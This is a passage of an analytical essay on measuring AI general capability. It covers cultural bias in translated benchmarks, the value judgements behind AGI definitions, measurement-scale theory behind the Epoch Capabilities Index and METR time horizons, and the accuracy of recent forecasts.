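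Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent, and thought that modern life had taught them to take abstract problems seriously. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later found that the tests didn't satisfy measurement invariance between generations, so part of the rise in scores came from changes in how the tests worked. None of this explains differences within a generation, which can have other causes.

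No AI system suffers from a biased test as the Kpelle farmers could have, and a language model can usually sort objects either way if someone explains what they want. However, the Flynn effect matters for any definition that compares machines with people. An AI system that matched the median Dutch conscript of 1952 would have fallen to the 9th percentile by 1982 without changing. Google DeepMind's proposed percentiles would have the same weakness unless they included a date. The ARC puzzles look rather like Raven's matrices, so people everywhere wouldn't necessarily find them equally easy, even though the puzzles don't use language.

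### How much of MMLU is Western

Cultural content is easier to find in tests of knowledge. Developers often translate the exam questions in MMLU to compare models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and recruited 200 annotators to decide whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. By majority vote, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) did.

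| Subject area | Questions needing such knowledge |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 442 of 650 (68%) |
| Social sciences | 208 of 600 (35%) |
| Business | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Medicine | 19 of 350 (5%) |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 23 of 950 (2%) |
| Other | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Annotators labelled 86.5% of the cultural questions as Western, and almost three-quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. South Asian culture came next, with 4%. Of the questions that depended on a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

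The introduction to *Global MMLU* describes the whole 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, which is too high. The percentages above give roughly 24%. But the sample counts every subject equally, while MMLU has more than 1,500 questions on professional law and only 100 on some other subjects, so the share in the full benchmark could well be higher.

Not all of these questions are faulty, since a question about American history should require knowledge of American history. But it is a mistake to translate them into Swahili and treat the total score as a measure of how well a model serves Swahili speakers. The questions about moral scenarios are a clear example, because their instructions specify the moral standards of the United States.

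Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, on only the culturally sensitive questions, and on only the neutral ones. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed position on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to match the full ranking more closely. The culturally sensitive set is also smaller and therefore noisier, and more than half of it comes from the humanities.

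Language seems to matter more than cultural content. Singh and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy varied between languages, using the standard deviation in percentage points:

| Languages | Neutral questions | Culturally sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Much training text available | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| A moderate amount | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Little | 6.4 | 6.8 |

Accuracy was also much lower in languages with little training text. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have probably narrowed these gaps, but scores on English tests can't show by how much.

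Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples for the AGI Score are in English and "not culturally agnostic", and the first limitation matters more. The sample questions on history and culture lean towards the West, with the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement and classical sculpture, although one concerns Iran's Guardian Council. Replacing them all would barely change the total, because history and culture account for only 4 of the 100 points. But the sample questions are in English throughout, and English usage is one of the reading and writing abilities. A system could therefore score 100% and be useless to someone who speaks only Hausa.

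One could defend this because a well-educated adult may also speak only one language. That defense works if the score is meant to show that a machine matches one such adult, but not if someone uses it to predict what the machine will do for people around the world.

### Values in the definition

Even a perfectly translated test depends on someone's decision about what counts as intelligence. Pothos and Widdows connect the usual definition to a Western tradition that prized written language. British civil service examinations, which followed an 1854 report, were meant to separate "mechanical and intellectual labour", and identified intellectual labour with writing. On this view, the person who could describe a broken boiler and order the parts was more intelligent than the person who mended it. Alan Turing made a similar distinction in 1950 when he proposed testing a machine through typed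 conversation.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of AGI contains choices of this kind. They call intelligence a "thick" concept because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. Health is another example. Doctors can measure blood pressure without a value judgement, but they need one to decide which conditions count as healthy.

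Definitions of AGI differ in which abilities they count as intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people value. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to score. Other writers include them, as in Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an average American home. Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for achieving its goals, whatever they are. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing would reject the formula regardless of the scores it produced.

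Several definitions also treat intelligence as a property of one individual. Greenfield found the same assumption in human testing. It fits AI less well now that many systems work as teams of agents.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think these choices are unavoidable and therefore not a flaw, but they object to presenting them as purely technical. Morris and colleagues, for instance, set out to provide a common language for measuring progress, but rejected a test of whether AI can make money partly because it might encourage dangerous systems. That may be a good reason, but it is a judgement about which risks matter.

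This criticism applies to AI with little change, since it concerns the people who write definitions. But it is easy to take too far. Value judgements determine what to test, but once a test is chosen, a system either passes or fails. Two people who disagree about whether making coffee belongs in the definition of AGI can still agree on whether a robot made it. Publishing separate results for each ability lets readers weight the abilities by their own priorities, which a single total prevents.

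In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop organising the field around AGI. Two of the six traps they describe are presuming that the goal is neutral and treating the exclusion of some communities as normal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related question of whether countries that import a definition can contest or revise it.

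### Eugenics and the 1994 statement

Some critics object to the origins of the idea of general intelligence. Francis Galton, who pioneered mental testing, also coined the word "eugenics" for efforts to improve humanity through selective breeding. In the twentieth century, American officials used IQ tests to help classify people as "feeble-minded", and states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

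This history resurfaced in AI in March 2023, when Microsoft researchers released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. The paper's first version took its definition of intelligence from a statement that Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. In that statement, intelligence is "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

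Gottfredson wrote the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race and intelligence to social policy. Of the 131 researchers she invited to sign, 52 did. The statement also gave different average IQs for Black and white Americans and declared that the tests were not culturally biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans. After critics pointed this out, the Microsoft researchers removed the citation. Later versions of their paper describe intelligence informally, in terms of reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

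In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broader argument that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they believe carried those values into AI. In their view, discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the argument as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

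Even if this history is right, it doesn't show whether a test is valid. Galton and another eugenicist, Karl Pearson, also developed the correlation coefficient, which critics of IQ use as readily as defenders do. Similarly, removing the citation from *Sparks* didn't make the paper's demonstrations of what GPT-4 could do any stronger or weaker. A respectable origin doesn't guarantee that a test will be used well, either. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to identify French schoolchildren who needed special help, and American eugenicists adopted its successors within a few years.

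An idea's origins can still be a good reason to look for particular mistakes. People who wanted to rank human beings had a motive to prefer one number to several, so it is reasonable to check whether the use of a single number rests on evidence or on that motive. Gebru and Torres's claims about present attitudes and harms also don't depend on where the idea of AGI came from. If AI systems harm marginalised groups, that harm would be just as serious if the idea had different origins.

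### Who pays for a bad score

Culturally biased tests can harm companies that develop AI. For example, a developer that builds a model for Southeast Asian languages may struggle to attract customers who compare models on American law and history. But AI has no close equivalent to the harm that led to *Larry P.*, because a model does not lose an education when it fails a test.

Repeated use of a test can also make its results come true. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of a school that uses test scores to give some children fewer resources. Those children may then do worse on later tests, which seem to confirm the first result. They see a similar loop in AI, where approaches that do well on popular benchmarks attract the money and researchers needed to improve them further.

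Languages could easily fall into the same loop. A developer that never tests in Hausa has little reason to collect Hausa text, so its model stays poor in Hausa, and few Hausa speakers use it or complain. Singh and colleagues warn that models trained to do well on translated MMLU may also absorb its cultural slant. They recommend publishing separate results for culturally sensitive and neutral questions, and paying people to check translations. These measures would help, but a translated benchmark can only contain what its English-speaking writers thought to include. To find out how well a model answers the questions Hausa speakers have, evaluators would need Hausa speakers to write the test.

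## Units: whether capability scores measure amounts

Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a good test written by Hausa speakers. Each model is better than the one before, but the step from 60% to 80% could be a far larger or smaller improvement than the step from 40% to 60%, even though the gaps in score are equal. Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down is comparing steps like these.

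### Three kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much someone can change the numbers without losing the information in them. Three of his types matter here:

| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | finishing places in a race | anything that keeps the order | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | degrees Celsius | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C |
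| Ratio | length | multiplying by a positive constant | A is twice B |

For example, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because those temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale.

IQ scores are spaced to fit a normal curve. They look like an interval scale, but the difference between 85 and 100 equals the difference between 130 and 145 only by convention.

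### Michell's objection and the replies

Since the 1990s the Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued that psychologists should test whether an attribute is a quantity before they build a scale for it, and that most of them simply assumed it. Length is a quantity because lengths add, as anyone can check by laying two one-metre rods end to end beside a two-metre rod. An attribute can have an order without being additive in this way. One person may reason better than another without there being any fact about how much better. Stevens made it easier to assume that attributes are quantities by defining measurement so loosely that assigning numbers by almost any rule would count.

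Defenders of item response theory reply that their models supply a unit. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, every question has the same slope, so one extra unit of ability multiplies a person's odds of success by the same factor on every question. The model is more than a convention because it can fail to fit the answers. But Michell found that if questions were perfect, so that everyone above a certain ability passed and everyone below it failed, the answers would reveal only the order of the test-takers. The unit would vanish as the test improved, which is strange. Lewis discusses this problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) and tentatively answers that a graded chance of success carries information that a strict pass or fail lacks, provided the gradation comes from ability and not from noise.

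Conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, meets Michell's demand more directly. It tests whether two attributes, here ability and difficulty, are quantities, using only the order of the results that depend on both. One condition is that questions keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Another limits how ability and difficulty trade off. Suppose Ben is at least as likely to solve a hard question as Ann is to solve a medium one, and Cara is at least as likely to solve the medium question as Ben is to solve an easy one. If ability and difficulty add up, Cara must be at least as likely to solve the hard question as Ann is to solve the easy one. If she isn't, no additive scale fits. Luce and Tukey proved that when conditions like these hold throughout, along with some technical ones, both attributes can be measured on interval scales. Michell accepts this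 as the right kind of test but complains that psychologists rarely run it.

Even when test results fit a scale on which ability and difficulty add, the choice of scale remains open. Exponentiating that scale gives another on which ability and difficulty multiply, and it fits the results equally well.

Many psychologists take the more relaxed view that a scale is justified by what it predicts. IQ predicts school grades whether or not its points are all the same size. Lewis adds that ordinary statistics still work on a somewhat uneven scale, partly because researchers often conclude only that one group scores higher than another. This is a good defence of IQ as a predictor, but it can't establish the shape of a trend, because an uneven scale makes the same predictions as an even one if the formula that uses it is adjusted to match.

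### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its numbers

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an item response model in which whole benchmarks take the place of questions. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Collect models' scores on the benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end reveal little about how strong it is.
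2. Assume that every expected score follows the S-shaped item response curve, 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope.
3. Estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power.
4. Stretch and shift the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

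The third step connects models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model C scores 50% on the harder one. Model B takes both, scoring 88% on the easier and 27% on the harder. The formula places B 20 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's. The benchmarks are therefore 30 points apart, and so are A and C.

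Slopes differ across real benchmarks. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The curves also cross. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The benchmarks don't keep the same order of difficulty for every model, so the index can't get its units from the simplest form of conjoint measurement.

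The fourth step is necessary because the scores have no fixed zero or unit size. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), but that doesn't make it 16% more capable than GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used different anchors and scored GPT-5 at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 46% on that scale and is 15% on the current one.

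Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a single ECI value means nothing on its own, but it claims that the scale has equal intervals. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend should indicate faster or slower progress. The *FAQ* also says that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate as the index.

People's impressions of progress don't clearly support the claim that the index's intervals are equal. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, or that sparse data distorted the early estimates. Both explanations are plausible, but impressions can't be evidence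 for equal intervals if they are discounted whenever they disagree with the index.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's essay turns these difficulties into a general argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Claims about the speed of progress, or the size of a leap, need a scale with equal intervals of capability.
2. A benchmark score shows which model is better but not by how much. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.
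3. Chess-style ratings have a real unit, the odds of winning, but being a thousand times likelier to win isn't being a thousand times better.
4. The ECI's intervals come from the curve its designers assumed.
5. Hours, money and prediction errors have real units, but they measure something other than capability.
6. No other available measure does better, so nobody can at present say how fast capability in general is rising.

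Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864). But the two imply different gains in capability from the same benchmark scores. On a single benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% is about equal to a rise from 88% to 95% under the S-curve, but more than three times as large under the straight line.

Lewis regards that choice as fairly minor, because the broad trend looks similar either way. A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, since there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share one. Without that assumption, someone could stretch any part of the capability scale, stretch the benchmarks' curves there to match, and leave every predicted score unchanged, so the scores would determine only the order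 of the models.

One commenter replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another pointed out that measuring temperature was no simpler, since different kinds of thermometer disagree between the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Scientists and engineers manage with models that predict the outcomes they need from what they can measure, and they keep checking those models. Lewis allows that this could also work for AI, but notes that early thermometers disagreed by small distortions, whereas measures of AI progress differ in the basic shape of their curves.

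The best reply, which Lewis partly concedes, is that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without having a unit for them. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, some ways of stretching the ECI are too extreme to take seriously. The sixth premise is therefore too strong if it means that every increasing scale is as good as every other. It still holds when the comparison is close, as it often is when people ask whether progress has recently sped up.

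### A linear score and its exponential

Suppose the best model's score rises by 10 points a year. The second scale below doubles with every 10 points, and the third halves its distance from 100:

| Year | Original score | Doubling scale | Halving scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 140 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 87.5 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. Progress is steady on the first, accelerates on the second and slows on the third, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether progress is speeding up.

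The doubling scale is a legitimate way to describe the same results as the index. On WeirdML, each 10-point gain in ECI multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, so a steady rise in the index is an exponential rise in that ratio. A commenter on Lewis's essay made much the same point about the apparent conflict between the ECI's straight line and the steep curve of METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

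### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

Ho and colleagues tested for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the leading models. At the best-fitting breakpoint, April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The simulations also assumed that capability has a true unit and grows linearly, so the 38% doesn't include the risk that unequal units on the scale could create an apparent acceleration.

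Smoothly rescaling capability scores can create or remove a gradual acceleration, but it can't hide a sudden change in pace. If the pace of progress nearly doubled on a particular day, exponentiating the score would multiply the slopes just before and just after that day by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 1.95. The data don't clearly show whether the change was sudden or gradual. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics.

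The size of the scale's units could also have changed around 2024. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time of the first reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, the same real improvement would raise a model's score more after 2024. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the index may already correct for it.

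Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find one in the fourth, WeirdML. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rise by 14 points a year for leading reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning ones. Something probably did change in 2024, because developers changed how they trained models and the scores moved soon afterwards. The claim that general capability began to rise twice as fast is much less certain. Refitting the index with differently shaped curves for different benchmarks would be a useful check.

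### Hours, money and errors

Capability measures in units such as hours, which don't depend on any theory of intelligence, have a true zero and allow ratios. People can also understand them without knowing item response theory. A manager can plan work around a system that finishes eight-hour tasks, but can't do so with only a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Equal differences in hours need not be equal differences in capability. By the figures Lewis cites, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, that single update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, which would make exponential growth in hours compatible with steady growth in ability.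 Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before testing for acceleration, because this makes progress roughly linear. Steady progress in its test therefore means exponential growth in hours. The hours also depend on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on some tasks from METR's codebase.

Similarly, a drop in the error rate, whether measured in percentage points or as a ratio, doesn't show how much the improvement is worth unless we know the job. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold reductions. In a job with 100 independent steps that must all succeed, the first raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 37%, and the second raises it to 90%.

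Lewis thinks money is the least bad unit because it measures something people care about directly. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, but not how much more capable the model is. Extrapolation can also be unreliable even when the unit is sound. One commenter observed that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

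## What the critiques do to forecasts

Extending a trend line has the same requirements as more sophisticated ways of forecasting. The forecaster has to define an outcome clearly enough that people will later agree whether it happened, and find an indicator that moves with it. The relation between the two then has to last until the date being forecast. The indicator doesn't have to be a real mental ability, or even an ability, just as insurers predict car accidents partly from postcodes.

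### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or training compute. Fitting one normally means training several models of the same design, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 existing models from 21 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. It reduces the models' benchmark scores to a few principal components, of which the first captures nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%.

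Two equations then link compute to performance on a harder task:

S = θ log C + ν

log(P / (1 − P)) = βS + α

C is training compute, S is the model's position on the components, and P is its success rate on the harder task. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The second equation is the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to all families together. Suppose there is one component, with β = 1 and α = −3. Models at S = 1 and S = 2 would succeed 12% and 27% of the time, and a future model at S = 4 would succeed 73%.

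Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from small models alone.

The predictions don't depend on interpreting the three components as general, reasoning and programming capability. Replacing the components with three different mixtures of them and adjusting β to match would give identical forecasts, so the dispute over whether g is real doesn't affect the predictions.

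Later work found more practical limits. Kearns reports that the components mostly reflected model size and overfit the original benchmarks. A model that separated size from capability predicted unseen benchmarks better. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested the method on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 76.7% of the scores missing, and its own method estimated the missing scores more accurately. But it considers observational scaling laws better suited to predicting a model stronger than any in the table, which is what forecasters usually want to do.

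The S-shaped curve has fit the data reasonably well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted one to the best scores that closed frontier models reach on GPQA Diamond at each level of compute, and a more flexible curve fitted to the same scores looked much the same.

The best number of factors is less clear. *One Capability or Many?* predicted scores on benchmarks of economically useful work. Several factors predicted the scores better than one general index with linear methods, but the index did better with methods based on decision trees. The linear methods fitted best, which slightly favours several factors.

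### METR's time horizons

Principal components are hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, instead measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in skilled-human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how this worked for the 228 software tasks METR used until May 2026:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR lacked enough valid human times and used an expert's value.
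2. AI models attempt the same tasks several times. How long they take doesn't count.
3. A curve relates each model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
4. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%.

With β = 0.6, a model with a horizon of ten hours would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 50-hour one. Its chance of completing a ten-hour task would be 50%, which is too low to rely on.

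METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but the tasks changed in between. For 2019 to 2025, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days.

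The choice between these trends greatly affects the forecast. Going from 27 hours to 2,000, about what a full-time employee works in a year, requires 6.2 doublings. That takes 22 months at the recent pace and 40 months at the older one.

Errors in the human times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the recent pace of doubling, that would shift a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time would also be wrong, however, if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

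Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness when they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with item response theory. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The systems' estimated abilities, rescaled but not converted into human time, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress on its tasks even where the hours are misleading.

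Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation could also flatten or steepen for tasks longer than those tested. If it flattened, horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement in the models, and if it steepened, horizons could stall while models kept improving.

### Running out of tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of ten hours or sixty. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress from the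 low end to the high end would take 13 months.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Cotra notes that METR more often has to estimate how long humans would take on long tasks.

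The November update also includes work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure doesn't apply to these kinds of work.

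### Two wordings, 69 years apart

A forecaster with a perfect indicator could still get very different dates by changing the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey of AI experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question was about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the first milestone should more or less bring about the second, but the medians were 69 years apart.

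These forecasts date from 2023 and are not a reliable guide to when either event will happen. The gap between them is still informative because neither question mentions a test or a theory of intelligence, so better psychometrics wouldn't have closed it.

Forecasting questions try to avoid this problem with explicit resolution criteria, but the criteria differ enormously:

| Question | What resolves it |
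|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense language test and an SAT mathematics exam, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car |
| Expert-panel questions on benchmarks | A published score on a given date |
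| Questions on revenue | Companies' reported or estimated sales |

The two long-running questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, require a system to pass every item, so the date depends on the hardest one. For the second question, that could well be assembling a model car, in which case a forecaster would learn more from progress in robotics than from exam scores. The first question also limits how many SAT papers the system may have trained on, so a leading model could be far better at mathematics than required and still fail to qualify because its developer trained it on most of the internet, which included too many of them.

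Narrow questions are easier to settle, but someone then has to argue separately that the answer tells us anything about AGI.

### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most.

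| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
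| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. That reason has nothing to do with psychometrics. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

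That second mistake is about units. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% is almost as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because the first roughly doubles the odds of success and the second multiplies them by 2.25. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, a straight line reaches 90% after seven more years, but an S-curve reaches it in about four and a half.

Doubts about validity probably made one of Todd's forecasts worse. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights, so he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers,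 the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. It was reasonable to question whether FrontierMath measured mathematical creativity, but that doubt didn't justify assuming that creativity would come much later.

Underestimation seems to explain more of the forecast errors than psychometric flaws do. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which involves no test of ability. These results aren't independent, though, since one unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them.

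Some people also expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described a rapid path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

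### When the old relation stops holding

A benchmark that has long predicted performance at work can stop doing so once developers train for it directly, even if the earlier data showed a strong general factor. Suppose performance at office work has improved by one point for every two points on an index of mathematics and coding. Developers then concentrate on mathematics and coding, and the index rises 20 points. A forecaster would expect office work to improve by 10 points, but it improves by only 3.

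Something like this may already be happening. Epoch AI notes that the fields where it found faster progress have answers that a computer can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Less checkable work may not have sped up as much. Krakauer's samples are too small to establish that the general factor is weakening, but forecasters can already look for a change by fitting the relation to older models and testing it on newer ones, provided they measure the outcome directly and not just the index.

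Forecasters also have to switch to harder tests when benchmarks saturate, and each switch can change what the trend measures. FrontierMath, at 94%, has little room left to show further progress. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* suggests that when one benchmark stops separating the leading models, the informative differences move to another.

Ho and colleagues link old and new benchmarks on one scale to avoid starting again. They admit that a single number can't fully capture capability, but their scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). Extending their trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula uses 168-hour weeks, so the central forecast is about 70 working weeks. The interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of the trend, not the chance that the link between scores and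 horizons will change.

### From benchmark tasks to jobs

Most people who ask for an AI forecast want to know what AI will do outside a test. One approach is to test models on real work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. In mid-2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at over 70%. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will be 88% to 97% by 2030.

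This indicator is much closer to the outcome than a mathematics score. But "success" means work of minimally sufficient quality, and the researchers chose tasks that language models could plausibly do. A job also includes tasks outside that selection, and someone has to notice the failures. Nguyen and Fithian add that human time was a poor predictor of AI success in this data, as METR had also found for video understanding. Software horizons therefore can't be applied directly to other occupations.

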